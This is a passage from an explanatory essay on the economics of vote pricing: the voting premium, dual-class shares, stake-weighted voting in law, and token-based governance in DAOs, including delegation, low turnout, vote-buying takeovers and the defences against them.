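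The price of a vote can be negative, meaning that a share with a vote sells for less than one without. Of the 40 studies, 27 found this for at least some companies. Many researchers attribute it to voting shares being harder to trade. Levit and colleagues show that it can also happen because small shareholders benefit from what a large one does. Suppose most small shareholders mildly favour a plan, but a few hate it so much that the average small shareholder dislikes it. A fund dislikes the plan too, but less than the average small shareholder does. Each share the fund buys makes the plan less likely to pass, which raises the value of a share more for the average small shareholder than for the fund. Sellers therefore raise their price faster than the fund's own valuation rises. Although the vote is useful to the fund, the fund buys fewer shares than it would if they had no votes, and the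 share price ends up lower.

Levit, Malenko and Maug (2021) pointed out in an early draft of *The voting premium* that a large shareholder may also sell shares to small shareholders at a premium, giving up influence. So a high price for votes doesn't show that anyone is gathering them.

The older theory, that votes are valuable because a bidder may one day pay for them, explains only part of the evidence. Levit and colleagues multiplied the premium that bidders paid for voting shares by how often companies in the studies were taken over. The result was about 6% of the share price, but those companies' voting shares sold for about 22% more than their other shares.

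### Dual-class shares

A company with dual-class shares gives one class more votes per share than another. For much of the twentieth century the New York Stock Exchange refused to list such companies. In 1985 Harry DeAngelo and Linda DeAngelo found 78 such companies on other American markets, out of thousands. In most of them, the people in charge had enough votes to block any takeover, often to keep a family in control.

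Many technology companies now list this way. Figma, which makes design software, went public in New York in July 2025 with Class A shares that carry one vote and Class B shares that carry 15. Both classes have the same claim on profits. Dylan Field, its co-founder and chief executive, held nearly three quarters of the votes after the listing, partly because he also had the right to vote the other founder's shares.

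Under this structure, the Class B shares have half of the votes when they make up a sixteenth of all shares, and three quarters when they make up a sixth. A person who held that sixth and nothing else would bear 10 of a loss of 60, so they would gain from any plan that cost the firm 60 and brought them more than 10. This does not mean that a particular founder would pursue such a plan, and the law limits what controlling shareholders may take for themselves. But controlling shareholders have much less financial reason to avoid such plans than they would if every share had one vote.

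Buyers of Class A shares know this and can pay less for them. Burkart and Lee (2007), in *The One Share – One Vote Debate*, therefore argue that protecting small shareholders is a poor reason for the law to require one share, one vote. If investors expect a founder to take 5 from the firm, they pay 5 less when it lists, so the founder bears the loss. This argument assumes that investors can predict the founder's conduct many years ahead.

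Burkart and Lee think a better reason to require one share, one vote is that an owner who controls a firm but receives little of its profit can block takeovers that would make it more valuable. But weakening such owners strengthens managers, whom scattered small shareholders supervise badly. Burkart and Lee leave open whether a legal requirement would do more good than harm, particularly in countries where large owners usually supervise managers. They are more critical of caps on how many votes one owner may cast. Caps protect managers from both takeovers and large shareholders, so they have the drawback of dual-class shares without the benefit of an active owner.

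### Should votes follow stakes?

One share, one vote is a special case of a broader principle, that people should have more say in a decision the more it affects them. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey defended this principle for democracy in general in 2010, writing that power should be "in proportion to people's stakes". The principle gives people equal votes when their stakes are equal, and sole control of decisions that affect nobody else, such as whom to marry. Majority rule by itself doesn't give them that control. Most democracies already apply a rough version of the principle, since only the residents of a town elect its council.

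On a yes-or-no question, weighting votes by stakes picks the option with the greater total value to voters. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a city that votes on whether to allow taller buildings. Ten per cent of residents are tenants who could lose their homes, and each values the change at 100. The rest are homeowners, who each value stopping it at 1. For every 100 residents, the proposal fails by 90 to 10 when votes are equal but passes by 1,000 to 90 when they are weighted by stakes.

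Weighting votes by stake helps less when there are more options. Rankings don't show how much better a voter's first choice is than their second, so without weights, any rule that doesn't use chance can pick a winner that is almost worthless compared with the best option. Flanigan and colleagues proved that if each person votes for a favourite and votes are weighted in proportion to stake, the winner is worth at least a third of the best option when there are three, and a quarter when there are four. No other rule without chance guarantees more, and weighting doesn't help most commonly used rules. If stakes are only roughly estimated, there is still a guarantee, but it weakens in proportion to the error.

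The main difficulty is deciding who estimates each person's stake. Shares solve this for one kind of stake, because the company can count them and easily disprove a false claim to more. But shares don't show everything a person stands to lose. An employee with no shares may lose far more from the closure of a factory than C, who holds 20. A loss of 4.50 may also be trivial to A but serious to someone poorer, so the share count measures money at risk rather than welfare at risk.

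*Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973) brought weighted voting in public elections before the US Supreme Court. The district stored and distributed water for about 193,000 acres of California farmland, on which only 77 people lived. Four companies farmed 85% of the land. Only landowners could vote for the district's board, with one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. The largest of the four, the J. G. Boswell Company, had 37,825 votes, enough to elect a majority of the board.

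The Court had ruled in the 1960s that state legislatures must follow one person, one vote, but it allowed the district an exception by six votes to three. The district did little except manage water for farming, and charged its costs to landowners in proportion to the benefits their land received. The majority therefore thought it reasonable to give votes only to the people who paid, in proportion to what they paid. This is close to the argument for one share, one vote.

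Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that during a flood in 1969, the board declined to divert the water into a neighbouring lake bed, where Boswell leased farmland, and the water rose in the district instead. Residents who owned no land had their homes and safety at stake but had no vote. Landowners' votes roughly matched what they paid toward the district's costs, but not the damage its decisions could do. Boswell's lease elsewhere also gave it an interest separate from its stake in the district's land, much as Perry's shares in King gave it a separate interest at Mylan.

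In 1981 the Court voted five to four to extend the exception to a much larger district in Arizona. Landowners there voted by acreage, although the district also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom had no vote. The majority reasoned that these people were customers, like those of any power company. But the district supplied their whole area, so those without a vote couldn't easily switch to another supplier either.

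Even with perfect estimates of each voter's stake, a town would have to set new weights for every proposal because stakes change, and whoever set the weights would often decide the result. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that the public may not accept any argument for giving one group more votes. In such cases, they suggest letting people divide a fixed amount of voting power among several elections, as storable votes and voice credits do. This assumes that everyone has about as much at stake overall.

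Some people reject the principle that those with more at stake should have more votes. They think citizens should have equal votes because they have equal standing, and that a person with little at stake in a particular law is still a full member of the society that makes it. Defenders can answer that tenants who lose their homes to a majority with little at stake aren't being treated as equals either. This answer is strongest where the people with most to lose are few or poor. When stake is measured by property, the extra votes go to people who already have the most, and in the Tulare Lake basin most of those votes belonged to companies.

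## What happens in organisations run by token vote?

A DAO's token can serve as money, a vote and sometimes a share. Its owner can sell it, borrow against it and vote with it, and in a few DAOs also receives part of the profits. Anyone can buy tokens, and therefore votes, on an open market without giving a name, and a public ledger records most of what they do with them. This makes DAOs the closest thing economists have to a field test of votes that people can buy.

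### How a governance token differs from a share

Company shares come in several kinds, with different rights. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used ledger data from September 2025 to look for the counterpart of each kind of share in 48 large DAOs.

| Kind of share | In a company | Counterpart in a DAO | In the 48 DAOs |
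|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The most that the company may issue | The most tokens that the code allows | 30 set no maximum, and 19 of those don't limit yearly growth either |
| Treasury | The company holds them; no vote | Tokens in the DAO's own accounts | One DAO let them register to vote |
| Unvested | Promised to staff but not yet theirs; no vote | Tokens that a contract still locks | Five DAOs let them register to vote |
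| Outstanding | Investors hold them and can vote | Tokens that members hold | Where voting requires registration, members had registered 21% on average |

A company knows which shares it holds itself. DAO tokens are interchangeable, so a contract can't distinguish a treasury token from any other unless somebody identifies the account that holds it. Partly for this reason, 36 of the 48 DAOs count only tokens held by registered accounts.

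Claims on profit vary too. The financial services Angle, Balancer, Curve and Frax pay out part of their profits in proportion to votes. Members of DigixDAO once voted to dissolve the organisation and divide its treasury, which was worth more than all its tokens combined, as shareholders might wind up a company.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose A, who has 45 tokens, wants a DAO to pay for something. A needs the right to propose it. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 48 DAOs, found that 19 accept proposals only from people with a minimum number of votes, and 13 only from trusted members.

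After a delay of up to seven days, the contract takes a *snapshot*, a record of how many votes each account has. Tokens bought later don't count for this proposal, but a holder can usually sell the tokens that were counted and still vote, as a shareholder can after a company's record date. Voting stays open for a fixed time, often about a week. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and it reaches the *quorum*, the minimum number of votes it needs. Many contracts then hold it in a *timelock* for one to three days, so that people who dislike the result can withdraw their money. Anybody can then run the code that carries it out.

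Half of the 48 DAOs vote this way, on the ledger. The other half vote on a free website. A few trusted people then carry out the result from an account they control jointly, so they can block any proposal by not acting on it.

Members can also delegate their votes while keeping their tokens, and can change or withdraw the delegation before a later snapshot. In many DAOs, tokens carry no vote until their owner names a delegate, who can be the owner. If A never names one, B's 35 tokens outvote C's 20, and B decides everything although A owns the most tokens.

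### Tokens owned, votes delegated and votes cast

How concentrated power looks depends on what people count, as in the case of Compound, a lending service. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, measured the figures in the first two rows below in June 2025. The third row comes from older research that Pahari and colleagues cite.

| At Compound | Accounts needed for a majority |
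|---|---|
| Tokens owned | 19 |
| Votes delegated | 13 |
| Votes cast on an average proposal | 3 |

Voting power in most DAOs is more concentrated than this. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 DAOs as of 5 October 2026, with data on delegates for 52. The largest delegate held 45.0% of the delegated votes on average, and 41.6% in the median DAO. The ten largest held a median of 97.8%, and a median of two delegates was enough for a majority. The sample includes only DAOs that vote on a ledger and have a token with a market price. Only 25 of them had completed a vote in the past year, so the figures mix active and dormant DAOs.

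Concentration can also change quickly. ENS registers readable names for blockchain accounts. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found that it took at least 17 ENS delegates to form a majority. A year later, Messias and Ide found that one delegate had a majority alone.

Turnout is low. The median share of all tokens voted was 4.3% in Madhwal and colleagues' data, and Feichtinger and colleagues found an average of 5% in 2024. In *Economic DAO Governance*, Strnad (2024) attributes this to a problem Grossman and Hart identified among small shareholders, who don't find it worthwhile to study decisions. The record fits that explanation.

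Besides apathy, part of the explanation is that exchanges hold, on average, more than 10% of members' tokens and usually don't vote with them. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' Uniswap tokens in 2022, members protested, and Binance withdrew and called it a mistake.

Low turnout gives more power to those who vote. Suppose the owners of half the tokens do not vote, and the other voters, apart from a few large holders, favour a proposal by two to one. Those large holders can defeat it with 12.6% of all tokens, according to Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*.

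Quorums give little protection. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with delegates' votes, the largest delegate could meet it alone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes together, so nothing could pass until more members delegated. A delegate who meets the quorum can still lose if enough others vote no. These figures show only what delegates could do, not whether any of them cooperate, and one person may control several accounts.

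### Whom do delegates represent?

Delegation should help if members choose delegates who share their views. Messias and Ide collected discussions from 14 DAO forums and matched 391 participants to their blockchain accounts. They used language models to extract each person's interests, which fell into five groups, including people focused mostly on the treasury and people focused mostly on technical upgrades. They conclude that delegates often don't share their supporters' priorities, but they don't report how often this happens. Their evidence that delegation favours well-known people is stronger. The main website for choosing delegates sorts them by votes by default, and one ENS delegate had more than 6,600 supporters.

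Delegation concentrates votes in some DAOs but not in others. Pahari and colleagues compared the combined voting share of the ten largest voters with and without delegated votes. Delegation raised that share by 19.5 percentage points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, but made a negligible difference in about 40% of the DAOs that allow it.

Intermediaries can gather even more votes than delegates do. Members of Curve must lock up their tokens to vote, and those who want the most votes and profit must lock them for four years. Many instead give their tokens to a service called Convex, which locks them permanently, passes on most of the profit and issues a substitute token that members can sell. Like owners of non-voting preferred shares, these members receive income but give up their votes to Convex. Convex holds 53% of the votes at Curve, and similar services hold 57% at Angle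 and 65% at Balancer.

Counting accounts misses people who always vote together. Fábrega and colleagues therefore proposed *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, which groups voters with similar interests and measures how evenly tokens are spread among the groups. Interests can't be observed directly, so in practice they use voting records. In one version, the score is the number of times one must halve the total to get the largest bloc's share. The score is 0 if that bloc holds everything, 1 if it holds half and 2 if it holds a quarter. If A, B and C vote independently, the largest bloc is A, with 45 tokens, and the score is 1.15. If B and C always vote together, their 55 tokens form the largest bloc and the score falls to 0.86.

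They tested the measure on Uniswap, a token exchange whose members hold a trial vote before the binding one. They expected more agreement, and so a lower score, in the binding vote, and the score fell from 0.78 to 0.66. But the trial vote is free and attracts more voters, while the binding vote attracts more tokens, so some of the drop may come from differences in who took part.

The measure treats members who never vote as one bloc, which makes delegation look good. Suppose four members with different views have 10 tokens each, and absentees own the other 60, making them the largest bloc. If the absentees delegate equally to the four, each has 25 votes, and the score rises from 0.74 to 2. Each of the four still has a quarter of the votes cast, but a takeover is now more expensive. An outsider who could have won by buying just over 40 of the absentees' tokens now needs more than 50.

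### Trading before a vote

Someone who knows what a proposal will contain, or how a large delegate will vote, can trade on it before others know. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, review evidence of abnormal trading before proposals and votes. People can also trade to change the result. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) recalculated past votes using the tokens voters had held on each of the previous 100 days. In 1,202 proposals, or 14.8%, voters had traded enough tokens in that time to change the winner, and these changes were more common close to the vote. People who worked on the projects voted in 61% of those cases. These findings don't show that they did the trading, or that anyone traded to win.

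Other services sell votes without the tokens, which amounts to the empty voting known from companies. Paladin Lending lets holders put tokens in a pool and earn fees from people who borrow the votes. Borrowers never receive the tokens, so they need no collateral. In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that the pools held too few tokens for anyone to take over an organisation by this means alone. On Votium, buyers pay Convex's members for their votes. Researchers have also built prototypes of "Dark DAOs", which would hide such sales from other members, but none was known to be in use in 2024.

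Delegates may be cheaper to bribe than token holders, because a delegate can have many votes but own few tokens, and so lose little if the token's price collapses. But most delegates are publicly known, so taking a bribe would risk their reputation and perhaps prosecution.

### Three takeovers

Indexed Finance managed investment portfolios. By November 2023 most people had lost interest in it, but its DAO still controlled some valuable tokens. On 16 November an attacker bought governance tokens, delegated them to himself, proposed to give himself control, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens, all within ten hours. One of the founders called on members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

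Members feared another attempt, so they proposed to send the remaining assets to a contract that nobody could control. A day later a second attacker bought more tokens than the first and made a proposal like the first attacker's, and the members couldn't gather enough votes to stop it. But the members' vote had begun before this attacker bought the tokens, and its result would take effect first, so if both proposals passed, nobody would get anything. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000.

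The attack on Compound in July 2024 took more preparation. Over four months, 29 accounts received about 560,000 tokens from four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Splitting the tokens gave the attackers no extra votes, but it may have helped to hide them, since members suspected they held only about 325,000. The attackers' first two proposals failed, and fewer members voted against each new one. The third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, after the attackers cast 82% of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes.

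Buyers can also get control for very little money. *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* (Faridi, 2026) reported that an attacker took about $8.5 million from Term Finance, a lending platform, on 23 August 2026. The votes had cost about $951, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026), and the attacker didn't exploit a bug in the code. The platform then stopped taking deposits into the affected products and revoked the governance powers.

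Term was one of several cases in 2026. In July, attackers bought up votes and stole $20 million from BonkDAO, according to Antipov's *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (2026). In October, a last-minute ballot gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and about $1 million in collateral moved, a blockchain researcher told EconoTimes (*Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control*). The attacker later created 25 million new governance tokens, which shows why the lack of a maximum matters.

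### Do large holders have the most to lose?

Defenders of token voting use the same argument as defenders of one share, one vote, which is that large holders lose the most from a bad decision. The argument works if an attacker must own a large part of the organisation's value, but when turnout is low, a small holding can be enough. Suppose a DAO's tokens are worth $100 million and its treasury holds $10 million in other assets. If everybody votes, a majority costs more than $50 million, so stealing the treasury doesn't pay. If other members vote 4.3% of the tokens, an attacker needs only slightly more than $4.3 million of tokens, provided that the quorum is no higher and the purchases don't push up the price. Even if those tokens then become worthless, the attacker makes more than $5 million.

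Feichtinger and colleagues rarely found a treasury worth more than all the delegated votes once they excluded the DAO's own tokens. Someone with far fewer votes than the delegated total can still win when few delegates vote.

Term's attacker had at most $951 to lose. The tokens probably cost so little because they gave control over depositors' money but no claim to it. Token holders could therefore vote with hardly any stake, while the depositors, like the residents of the Tulare Lake district, had a stake but no vote. The defence is also weak for delegates and for people who borrow tokens, and it is strongest for members who must keep their tokens. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, no DAO that makes voters lock up tokens has suffered an attack by token purchase, although lockups also drove members to Convex.

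Other predictions are harder to test. Casella and colleagues showed that a vote market can leave a group worse off than majority rule, but a ledger records votes, not how much each result was worth to people. Token prices are a poor measure of that worth. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated votes and average returns, but they compared delegates in 2026 with returns going back to 2021. The record also can't rule out secret bribes or agreements, and members who often vote alike may simply share the same views.

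### Delays, vetoes and second chambers

A delay before voting defeats attacks that rely on flash loans, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to buy two thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, a digital currency project. An emergency rule let the attacker carry out a proposal at once, for a profit of about $76 million. A timelock, which delays a proposal after it passes, gives members time to notice a theft, but it can't prevent one unless somebody has the power to cancel the proposal. Nine of the 24 DAOs that vote on a ledger have no timelock.

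Some DAOs have rules for late votes like those at Compound. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think that either rule would probably have saved Compound, but the other 44 DAOs in their sample have neither.

Vetoes have the best record against takeovers. Of ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five failed, and in each of those Pahari and colleagues found a trusted party able to block the proposal. Among the successful attacks, only the one on Yuan Finance faced someone with a veto, who didn't use it. Ten cases are few, however, and Indexed Finance escaped through votes and a payment rather than a veto. Compound's members created a veto after the attack on their DAO.

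A veto gives up part of a DAO's purpose, because it lets one party override the token vote. At Venus, a lending service, one party cancelled a proposal that would have handed over control of the treasury, although most of the votes cast supported it. The same power could block a majority with honest aims. A veto also works only if somebody notices the proposal in time. In August 2026, Binance's security team spotted a proposal that threatened a DAO's $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before it could take effect, according to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026).

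Optimism and Arbitrum, which run networks built on Ethereum, divide power between token holders and a second body, which is the Citizens' House at Optimism and an elected Security Council at Arbitrum. Their scores of 0.99 and 0.93 are the highest of the seven DAOs that Fábrega and colleagues list. Uniswap, which has a single chamber, scores 0.74. But Fábrega and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare DAOs, and Optimism and Arbitrum differ from the others in many other ways.

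Strnad would let people bid for temporary control instead. Each bidder names a token price they promise to reach and the part of the gain they want to keep. Suppose there are 100 tokens at $1 each. One bidder promises $1.50 and asks for $10, which leaves the holders a gain of $40. Another promises $1.40 and asks for $5, which leaves them $35, so the first bidder wins. Winners put down a deposit and lose some or all of it if they miss their target, and anybody can challenge them with a new auction. Buying up votes would no longer secure control. Strnad limits the idea to DAOs whose token price reflects the value of the whole enterprise. Term's price evidently did not, since $951 bought control of $8.5 million.
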